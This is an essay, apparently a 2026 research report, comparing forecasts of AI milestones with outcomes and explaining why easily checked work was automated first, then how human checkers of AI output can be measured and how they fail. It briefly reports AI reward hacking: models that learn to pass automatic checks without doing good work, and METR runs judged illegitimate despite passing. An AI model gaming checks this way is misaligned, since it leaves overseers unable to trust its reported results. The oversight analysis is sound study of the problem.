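For the eleven milestones, the squared gaps in rank add up to 132.5. Laundry contributes 81 of this, the video task 30.25, and the other nine together only 21.25. The rank correlation is therefore 1 − 795/1320, or 0.40. Correcting exactly for ties gives 0.39, and ranking by the raw medians gives roughly 0.35. The agreement is weak, and random orderings of eleven items would produce a value at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time.

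Some of the judgement calls matter much more than others.

| Change to the comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| The running milestone does not count as reached | 0.41 |
| The theorems milestone does not count as reached | 0.44 |
| Folding speed does not matter, so laundry counts from June 2025 | 0.62 |
| Laundry is left out | 0.74 |
| Two games, Angry Birds and StarCraft, are added as not yet reached | −0.07 |

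It makes almost no difference whether a half-marathon counts as a 5 km race or whether AI chose its own theorems, because these milestones come near the end of the order either way. Laundry and the two video games have a large effect on how well the predicted order matches the actual one. Respondents placed laundry second, and AI has still not reached that milestone. They also expected AI to beat the best players of both games within about six years, but Levermore and Alexander both judged in 2023 that it had not. If the games are counted as not yet won, the predicted order was no better than chance.

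That last figure probably makes the survey look worse than it was. By the survey's definition, a task can be feasible even if nobody has bothered to do it, and few labs have much to gain from mastering Angry Birds. General game-playing has also improved since 2023. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) records that in June 2026 Anthropic's model Fable completed Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, perhaps close to the time a ten-year-old would need. The survey's order therefore seems somewhat better than guessing, with one very large mistake about handling cloth.

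Rank correlation also doesn't show the survey's other large mistake, which was in timing. Respondents put the Putnam contest and theorem-proving last among these eleven, and both did arrive late in the sequence, but the Putnam milestone came about 25 years before its raw median forecast and theorem-proving about 40 years before. Respondents had expected a robot to outrun people more than two decades before a machine matched the best mathematics students, but the mathematics milestone came four months earlier than the running one.

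Explaining a machine's moves in a game is the closest of the eleven milestones to oversight. Alexander and Levermore both counted it as reached by early 2023, well ahead of the forecast. It is still a poor stand-in for judging work, because a layperson may find an explanation clear and complete without being able to tell whether it is correct.

### Open problems in mathematics

Contest problems have known solutions, so they are an imperfect guide to research ability. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models answer ten research-level questions. Mathematicians had chosen questions unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

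The unit distance result three months later went further, because no one had known the answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), this question stood out among the thousands Erdős posed because it was simple to explain and mathematically deep. A simple statement also helps human checkers, because they can at least be sure what an AI system has set out to prove.

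In August OpenAI published solutions to ten open mathematics problems, found by an internal version of its next model, Astra. According to the company's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 at the prices for its existing model Sol. People then worked with Astra to turn the arguments into manuscripts. At that price, searching for a proof costs less than paying a mathematician for many weeks, and the time people spend understanding and writing up the result becomes a larger part of the expense.

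Such results are hard to count because open problems differ enormously in importance. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts only problems on lists that mathematicians had already drawn up, such as the Millennium Prize problems, Stephen Smale's list and Ben Green's 100 open problems. Between January and mid-August 2026, AI helped solve three of these problems, including the Jacobian conjecture from Smale's list. This method prevents anyone from picking easy problems afterwards, but it excludes everything that was not on a famous list. Planned Obsolescence used a looser standard and counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled by the same month with formally verified proofs.

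Even forecasters who followed the field closely were too cautious. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave AI about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science by the end of the year. In August it judged that AI had beaten this forecast in spirit. Several people objected that AI agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write the paper alone. If they were right, AI took over discovering proofs before it took over explaining them, which makes the proofs harder for humans to review.

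### Robots in laundries and homes

Two trials show how close robots have come to the survey's laundry milestone. Two robots from the start-up Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 cloth napkins in 24 hours, working at 60% of human speed and succeeding 99.4% of the time (Pierce, 2025, *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*). A robot from the French company Gobano Robotics picked white towels out of a heap for an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, with a 99.5% success rate and 68% of a human worker's output (DeGeurin, 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels*).

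The two trials used different machines and different cloth, so the rise from 60% to 68% is only a rough sign of progress. Both robots also had an easier job than a shop employee, because napkins and towels are flat rectangles, while shirts have sleeves and buttons and may be inside out. Counting the milestone as reached in June 2025 would therefore mean overlooking both the speed and the fact that neither robot folded shirts.

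Household tasks are harder still for robots. In October 2026 the roboticist Wai-keung Fung wrote in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that no robot could reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to folding and ironing them. The same article describes a humanoid robot that ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual report cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

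This record supports part of Moravec's argument. Machines could prove theorems, which people find very hard, before they could fold a shirt, which most people find easy. But Moravec expected machines to master movement late, along with perception, and robots now outrun every human on a prepared course. Skilled work with the hands has lagged in places where nobody has arranged the objects beforehand. The evidence fits less well with Frey and Osborne's prediction that robots would gradually overcome the problems of dexterity while originality protected jobs for longer.

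Robots also differ in how much supervision they need. Gobano says a central feature of its machine is that it can notice a bad fold and correct it without human help, which means that the robot does some of the evaluation as well as the execution. For some chores, a home robot called Neo is instead controlled remotely by a person wearing a virtual-reality headset. A customer could not tell these two arrangements apart from the finished laundry, but the first might need an operator only for occasional failures, while the second needs a full-time worker.

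### Truck drivers, salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers

The 2016 respondents also forecast when machines could fully take over four occupations. AI Impacts gives the raw answers, and Grace and colleagues give fitted medians, grouped by the region where respondents earned their first degree.

| Occupation | Raw median (years) | Median chance by 2026 | Fitted medians for Europe, North America and Asia (years) |
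|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 10 to 13 |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 30% | 10 to 20 |
| Surgeon | 30 | 5% | 31 to 46 |
| AI researcher | 50 | 0% | 80 to 124 |

Most of these dates lie in the future. People still drive trucks, serve in shops and perform operations, but this does not refute the forecasts, which were about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. Of these three jobs, truck driving has the earliest forecast date. The forecast covers the whole occupation, so a truck that drives itself on a motorway would not fulfil it if the job also involves loading, paperwork and city streets.

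The forecast for AI researchers has held up worst. Among respondents who answered in probabilities, the median chance that machines could do the job was 0% by 2026 and 1% by 2036. Machines had not fully taken over the job by August 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence, leading AI companies had not yet reached the point where they would rather lose all their human technical staff than their AI agents. But its author thought AI could begin to accelerate its own development explosively within the year. Whether or not that is right, informed people were by then debating timelines of months and years, while the survey's respondents had expected most of a century.

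Earlier evidence had suggested a longer wait before AI could take over long projects. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a test of AI research tasks from the 2025 AI Index, in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. That test covered the models of the time. By March 2026, AI could already complete longer software tasks than Planned Obsolescence had forecast in January.

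The survey's wording may explain part of the original mistake. It asked about proving theorems as a task but about AI research as an occupation, and respondents gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks. They would probably have given a date later than 2059 for the job of mathematician, which also includes choosing problems, teaching and refereeing papers. The forecasts therefore do not show that respondents thought AI research was harder than mathematics.

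Respondents' forecast that machines would replace surgeons decades before AI researchers now looks doubtful as well. AI became capable early on at programming and mathematical proof, which make up much of an AI researcher's work, but has been slow to master fine manual work in unpredictable surroundings. An operating theatre is far more orderly than a kitchen, so household robots are an imperfect guide to surgery. Still, hospitals have less reason now than in 2016 to assume that machines will replace surgeons first.

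### Passing a test and changing a job

People's use of AI at work has grown much more slowly than its test scores have improved. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a Pew survey in which 21% of US workers did at least some of their work with AI by late 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. Over about the same period, AI went from failing the hardest problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to perfect scores by several systems at the 2026 contest. The use recorded by Anthropic and by Bick and colleagues also falls well short of what language models could in theory speed up.

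Unreliability explains part of the delay. The research group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a given success rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* estimates that the horizon at 80% success is roughly a quarter as long as at 50%. A system that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would therefore reach 80% success only on tasks of about two hours, and many employers would want a higher success rate than that.

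Another part is the human work that surrounds the task. In 2025 OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI's work with that of experienced colleagues, on tasks such as writing reports. The professionals rated the best model's work as at least equal in just under half of the comparisons. The often-repeated figure that models do such tasks a hundred times faster and more cheaply covers only running the model. It omits the time people spend specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of the work. Where checking is slow, a job can change little for years after AI has learned to produce the first version.

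In January, Planned Obsolescence gave AI an 80% chance of being able, by the end of 2026, to organise a child's party for about twenty guests, including the invitations, food and budget. In August it was unclear whether any system could do this from start to finish, though AI could apparently handle each step. AI clearly still could not plan a wedding for a hundred guests, which Planned Obsolescence attributed to unreliability and poor judgement. That summer, the same models were settling open problems in mathematics. An employer who ranked jobs by the difficulty of their most impressive task would have expected AI to affect wedding planners long before mathematicians.

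Workers' jobs can be at risk even when a table of capabilities marks their task "not yet". Gobano's towel robot produces 68% of a person's hourly output but can work for 18 hours, so it can do a little over 12 hours of human work, or about one and a half ordinary shifts. Depending on the price, a laundry might reasonably buy one even though the robot fails the survey's milestone on speed.

Physical skills also spread more slowly than mental ones. A company that has trained a language model to review contracts can offer it to every law firm on the same day. Fung explains that a robot's skill at folding is harder to transfer because other robots have different hands, joints and sensors. A humanoid also has to keep its balance while it reaches across a table, unlike an arm bolted to the floor. Researchers are trying to reduce this problem by pooling more than a million recorded movements from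 22 types of robot. Until they succeed, the first shirt-folding robot will change fewer jobs than the first program that could write a good page of code.

This makes employment an unreliable test of the Frey and Osborne ranking. Their score covered only what computers could do, but an occupation could shrink for reasons unrelated to computers, or grow because computers made its services cheaper. Employment figures might therefore be a bad match for even a perfect forecast of what machines could do, or match a poor forecast by luck.

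Comparing the ranking with what AI can do is a fairer test, and it reveals a weakness. Mathematicians and floral designers had the same low score. AI can now do the original part of a mathematician's work, which Frey and Osborne thought was the hardest to automate. Floral designers still have some of the protection that shirt-folders have, because they pick up and arrange soft, irregular stems by hand. Frey and Osborne's method combined originality, social skill and dexterity into a single number, so two jobs could get the same score even if the obstacles to automating them were overcome decades apart.

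## Why easily checked work was automated first

Developers can train a model intensively on work that a program can score, which explains much of the order in which AI took over tasks. A program can check whether a formal proof is valid, for example, but nobody has written one that can judge whether a bouquet suits a funeral. Other factors also matter, including the supply of training data, the cost of physical trials and the difficulty of finishing a long task without a fatal mistake. Robots still fold shirts worse than shop employees do, even though anyone can see whether a shirt is neatly folded, and AI could write a good history essay by 2023 despite teachers' disagreement about what makes one good.

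### Learning from an automatic checker

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives a numerical reward for what works. When a program supplies the reward, training goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem and produces many attempts at it. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
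2. A program scores each attempt. It may run code against a set of tests, compare a number with an answer key, or send a proof to a proof checker.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts, and less likely to repeat the rest.
4. The cycle starts again with another problem.

Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times. Four attempts pass and score 1, and the other twelve score 0. In one common version of the method, the software subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each result, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore works best on problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder problems become useful as the model improves.

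The rules test of 2003 was whether anyone could write down how to do a task, but this kind of training only requires someone to write down how to recognise success. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, from the venture-capital firm Wing, calls mathematics and code the perfect fit because the reward is unambiguous and takes little computing power, and developers can calculate it millions of times.

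Strategy, care and management are harder to train by trial and error. A company that adopts a new strategy may wait three years for one result, which also depends on competitors and interest rates, and it cannot repeat those years with 15 other strategies. A nurse's patients may disagree about what good care is, and testing bad care on them would harm them. Developers can ask people or another model to score such work, but those scores cost more or are less reliable than automatic checks, and a model can learn to produce work that scores well without being good.

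Automatic scores can also mislead, because training rewards whatever passes the check. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a review of long software tasks that METR uses to test AI. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

### The verifier's rule

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this into a general principle, the verifier's rule. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions:

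- *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- *Speed*: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- *Scale*: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- *Low noise*: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- *Continuous reward*: it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse, as well as to pass or fail them.

A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some work takes longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a minute, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

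People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but once someone has written a thorough set of tests, a computer can check any number of solutions. Google's AlphaEvolve uses automatic checking to propose solutions, score them and build on the best. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one, a problem that satisfies all five conditions. One better arrangement counts as a discovery, so AlphaEvolve can be useful here without becoming good at geometry in general.

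Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks meet the first four conditions and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei points out, a test that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular, so the popular benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

Comparing different kinds of work by similar models is more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Two months later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models, including Astra's successor, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom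 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work is usually harder to score, but it also usually depends on more background knowledge, so these comparisons fit Wei's rule without isolating its effect.

Results from inside OpenAI fit this pattern less neatly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Code is the standard example of checkable work, so checkability does not guarantee success. The agents also did better at checking training runs than at writing complex inference code, which counts against a simple expectation that machines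 will learn to produce work before they learn to check it.

### Text, movement and the cost of trying

Essay writing is an exception, because AI learned it early without a reliable way to score essays. This was probably possible because so much text was available. A model can learn by predicting the next word of an existing document, and since the correct word is already there, nobody has to judge whether the document is well written. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. AI also learned simple programming early because programmers had published enormous amounts of code.

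There is no archive of hand movements comparable to the archive of written text. A video of someone folding a shirt shows where the fingers go but not how hard they grip. Researchers are pooling about a million robot movements, but even that collection is small by comparison.

Physical practice is also slow. At the pace of Dyna's napkin trial, a million attempts would take more than three years. If testing a short program takes one second, a thousand processors can test a million programs in under 17 minutes. A failed grip can also tear the cloth or damage the robot, whereas a failed program wastes only a little electricity. Wei attributes AI's much faster progress in the digital world than in the physical one to speed of iteration. Laundry is therefore slow to verify if "fast to verify" includes the time each attempt takes, and it breaks the rule only if the phrase refers just to looking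 at the finished shirt.

Simulation can remove some of this cost, which may help explain why robots could outrun people before they could fold shirts. Engineers can let a simulated robot fall thousands of times at little cost, and they can score its running by speed. Cloth bends and slips in ways that are harder to simulate accurately. This explanation is plausible, but the running record alone cannot confirm it, because robots also have the advantage of motors that do not tire.

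### Reliability over long tasks

A model that can do every step of a task may still fail to complete the whole task. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to establish how long each takes a person. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents that succeed typically finish several times faster than people.

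By October 2026, METR's corrected estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, as Metavert reports. The test had become too easy for newer models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, according to METR (2026), which considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, but does not give the success rate for tasks of that length.

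*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

A simple model shows what a 50% horizon could mean for somebody who needs reliable work. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however far it has got. Its chance of finishing then halves with each additional stretch of length *H*, the 50% horizon. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the chance of success is

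*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*H*).

Turning this around, the longest task the agent completes with probability *p* is *H* × log₂(1/*p*). With an *H* of 8 hours:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2.6 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 7 minutes |

If an AI has a constant failure rate and a 50% chance of finishing an eight-hour job, a supervisor who wanted each piece of the job to be 99% reliable would have to divide it into about 69 pieces and check every one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recounts the philosopher Toby Ord's 2025 argument that METR's data fit this model. The paper puts the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time at about a quarter of the length it completes 50% of the time, but the model predicts nearly a third.

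The measurements depart from the model. METR's first estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon were about 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate and just over one hour at 80%. A constant failure rate would have given 4.7 hours at 80%, so the agent was much less dependable on shorter tasks than its 50% horizon suggested. The gap widens at higher success rates. At 99%, a constant failure rate would give a horizon of nearly 13 minutes, while a curve of the type METR fits, drawn through the same two estimates, would give about nine seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. METR declines to publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on the choice of method.

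Failures also cluster in particular tasks. METR looked at six attempts by GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, at each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random, as the model assumes, all six attempts would have the same result on fewer than 7% of such tasks. Retrying a failed task will therefore often fail, but it is useful for a supervisor to learn which kinds of task the system cannot do.

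Difficulty also does not rise steadily with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Difficulty rose again for tasks longer than 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute time horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

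Checkability may also explain how AI agents have written programs that would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes two examples, a web browser and a compiler, which is a program that translates code for a computer to run. These projects were also very well specified. An agent that can test its code as it goes can find and repair mistakes, whereas in the constant-failure model every mistake is final. In work without such tests, early mistakes are more likely to remain in the finished work.

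Time horizons are therefore mostly evidence about work that a program can score. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons projected from METR's measure with success rates on real work at two AI companies, and found the projections 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The calculation is Naam's own and, as Naam discusses, some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

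Even on METR's own tasks, the horizons are less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So an employer can be fairly confident that the systems are improving quickly while being much less sure that a given system can do a given day's work.

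### One check for several steps

A company may also automate a step that AI does rather badly if the steps around it are already automated. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a data scientist who fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report. If AI does all three, the data scientist checks only the report. Giving one of the earlier steps back to a person would add work and might add another check.

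Suppose AI gets the analysis and report right 90% of the time, each check takes ten minutes, and the data scientist sends bad reports back until one is good. Checking then takes 11.1 minutes on average (10 ÷ 0.9). If AI also fetches the data, with an 80% success rate, the whole chain succeeds 72% of the time and checking takes 13.9 minutes. Letting AI fetch the data adds 2.8 minutes of checking, so it is worthwhile unless a person could fetch the data in less time.

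Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in records of how people use Claude. When similar steps occurred in different occupations, AI was more likely to do the step in occupations where it also did the neighbouring ones. The evidence is indirect because a language model worked out the order of the steps in each occupation. The weakness for oversight is the assumption that errors will be visible in the final report. If the AI fetched the wrong year's sales but analysed them perfectly, someone who sees only the report may not be able to tell.

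### Was Moravec's paradox ever tested?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested Moravec's observation that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Theorems and laundry seem to fit the pattern well, but a test would compare how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which are mostly easy for people and hard for machines, like football, or the reverse, like searching the web. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, like noughts and crosses, or hard for both, like predicting share prices. Leaving out those two groups would make the paradox appear true even if how hard a task is for people were unrelated to how hard it is for AI.

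Narayanan also doubts that the paradox can predict anything. Recognising objects in pictures was a favourite example of what machines could not do, until performance improved sharply around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book.

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) does not mention Narayanan but offers the best reply, because it makes the paradox testable. Erdil expects AI to master a skill early if evolution has done little to perfect it in people and developers can supply far more training data than a person sees in a lifetime. A rough sign of weak evolutionary pressure is a large gap between typical and outstanding performers with the same training. For example, some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others, while most adults are about equally good at picking up a cup.

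In December 2024, Erdil used this reasoning to predict that AI would take over abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, along with software engineering, before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The mathematical results of 2026 support an important part of that forecast. Narayanan's point about selection cannot explain why AI could prove theorems before it could do laundry, because the researchers' 2016 list included both tasks and they expected laundry first. Selection could still be part of the explanation if companies have put more money into language models than into robots.

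Erdil's success does not show why tasks were automated in this order, because Wei's rule also puts mathematics and code early. The two explanations differ over judgement in research, such as choosing which question to study. Erdil's reasoning places this skill early, unless a shortage of data delays it, because it evolved recently and varies greatly between people. Wei's rule places it late because it is very hard to score. METR's failed attempt to get useful test designs from AI supports Wei's rule. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also supports it, reporting in September that people still set the company's research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

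Narayanan's own suggestion is close to Wei's. An AI system can write millions of legal arguments, but it has no immediate and accurate way to check which ones are good, as it does for a chess game using the rules. On this view, whatever protection lawyers have from automation comes from courts being slow and judges disagreeing, and has little to do with evolution.

### Checkers who rarely learn whether they were right

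If that is broadly correct, the work left to people will increasingly be work whose quality is disputed, or slow or expensive to check. Such work depends more on human judgement, but that judgement may be less reliable because people learn from finding out whether they were right. A programmer who approves faulty code may see it crash the same afternoon, while an executive who approves a faulty strategy may have changed jobs before it fails, and can then attribute the failure to the market. This is an inference from how people learn, and the size of the effect will differ between professions.

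Faults can survive for a long time when nobody knows where to look. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that most everyday products have faults that make life worse and that a buyer who researched them thoroughly would find worth paying to fix. Most buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to correct them. The claim rests on one writer's experience, and according to the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks such cases are rare. But faults could go unnoticed in the same way in an AI-drafted strategy or care plan, even after several competent people have approved it.

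People can sometimes make hard-to-check work easy to check by agreeing on a standard and writing tests for it. This gives human reviewers better feedback, but also gives developers a score to train AI on, so the reviewers may not be needed for long.

Where no such test exists, feedback can be incomplete as well as late. A bank officer who approves an AI system's recommendation to lend will eventually find out whether the customer repays, but if the officer overrules the system and refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether that customer would have repaid. The officer can refuse good customers for years without learning that those refusals were mistakes.

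## When AI checks work better than people do

In a common plan for oversight, AI produces the work and people judge it. This plan depends on people judging better than AI, or at least noticing faults that AI misses. In some kinds of work people no longer judge better, and whether they notice faults that AI misses has to be tested case by case. Such testing can be difficult. Nobody can tell how well a bank officer judges borrowers, for example, without knowing which refused customers would have repaid. Researchers can get around this problem by planting known faults among sound items and recording which ones a checker flags.

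### Measuring a checker

A fair measure of a checker needs both the detection rate, which is the share of faulty items that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the checker flags by mistake. Psychologists combine the two rates into a single number for sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0. 5% lies below −1.645, so *z*(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who detects 50% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound items therefore has a d′ of 1.645. A reviewer who guesses will flag faulty and sound items at the same rate, so their d′ is 0.

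The measure d′ shows how well a reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones, regardless of how strict they are. If a reviewer with a d′ of 1.65 becomes more suspicious and wrongly flags 20% of sound items, they will catch 79% of faults, but their d′ will stay the same. A company that ranks its reviewers only by faults caught may therefore reward the most suspicious one.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use d′ to calculate how much people and machines add to each other. In their example, the reviewer with a d′ of 1.645 is paired with an automatic check with a d′ of 2.5. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the machine alone would detect 80% of faults, and the two together would detect 91%.

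To see where the 91% comes from, imagine that each checker gives every item a suspicion score. Sound items score 0 on average and faulty ones score d′, and both kinds vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. If the two checkers' scores vary independently, the best way to combine them is to multiply each score by that checker's d′ and add the results. In the combined score, the gap between faulty and sound items is *d*₁² + *d*₂², and the standard deviation is the square root of the same sum. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

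*d′*(joint) = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²).

When two checkers judge independently, the squares of their d′ values add. The person contributes 2.71 and the machine 6.25, for a total of 8.96, so the combined d′ is the square root of that, 2.99. Adding the person cuts the share of faults missed from 20% to 9%, even though the person is a much weaker checker than the machine. This is a good argument for keeping human checkers after a machine has overtaken them, provided that they judge independently and that somebody combines the two judgements sensibly.

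### Deference and shared blind spots

People often accept a machine's advice, or its silence, without enough independent checking, a tendency called automation bias. According to a 2010 research review that Gan and Gan cite, it affects experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions had prevented it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans to sort into standard categories, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell from 80% to 20%.

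A person can also resist the machine's influence and still add little, because both miss the same faults. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements may be correlated when both rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. If the two suspicion scores have a correlation of *r*, the best possible combination is

*d′*(joint)² = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*r d*₁*d*₂) / (1 − *r*²).

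For the reviewer and the machine in the example, this gives the following results.

| Arrangement | d′ | Faults detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1.65 | 50% |
| Machine alone | 2.50 | 80% |
| Both, independent | 2.99 | 91% |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.5 | 2.54 | 81% |
| Person always accepts the machine's verdict | 2.50 | 80% |

At a correlation of about 0.66, the person adds nothing. An employer who saw only the pair's results could not tell this apart from the person simply deferring to the AI.

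Gan and Gan suggest a test in which the employer measures the same people's d′ with and without the machine, then scores the machine alone on the same cases. If the people's d′ squared rises by less than the machine's own d′ squared, the shortfall is the combined loss from deference and overlap. If the machine reports only pass or fail, some of the shortfall may also come from losing information about how suspicious each item looked. The test needs a fair number of cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound items, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, which is small enough to separate a poor checker from a good one but too large to detect a small decline.

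### AI against well-paid peer reviewers

Peer review, in which researchers comment on a colleague's paper before publication, offers some of the most direct comparisons between AI and expert judgement. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI with human reviewers who worked in unusually good conditions. It used 124 papers submitted between 2019 and 2026 to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read a draft closely and help its author improve it. The service had collected 134 human reviews of these papers, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated their review as high or very high in quality.

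Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a prompt written for it and web access. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared each AI review with the human one. It ranked them overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and framing, and scored each from 0 to 10. GPT-5.5 saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

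King and Worthington report that an AI judge ranked the AI review above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the area. Because an AI judge may simply favour AI writing, they also asked three former journal editors to judge ten randomly chosen pairs, without telling them that AI had written one review in each. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. They still ranked higher when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and when they compared only reviews of similar length.

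In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers, but notes that nearly all the papers in the study were quantitative and that an AI had drawn up the areas for comparison. The first point limits how far the result extends to fields such as history, but the second does not explain the overall rankings or the editors' choices. Erz also reports doubts about whether the editors knew the papers' fields well enough. This objection is stronger, because an editor outside the field may prefer a fluent, thorough review without noticing that it missed the main problem.

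The study is less informative about oversight than its title suggests, because King and Worthington measured which review the judges preferred. They planted no faults, so their results give neither a detection rate nor a d′. They also did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers. RapidPeer reviewers help authors, whereas a journal's reviewers also advise an editor on whether to publish. A review can offer many useful suggestions and still miss an error that should have stopped publication.

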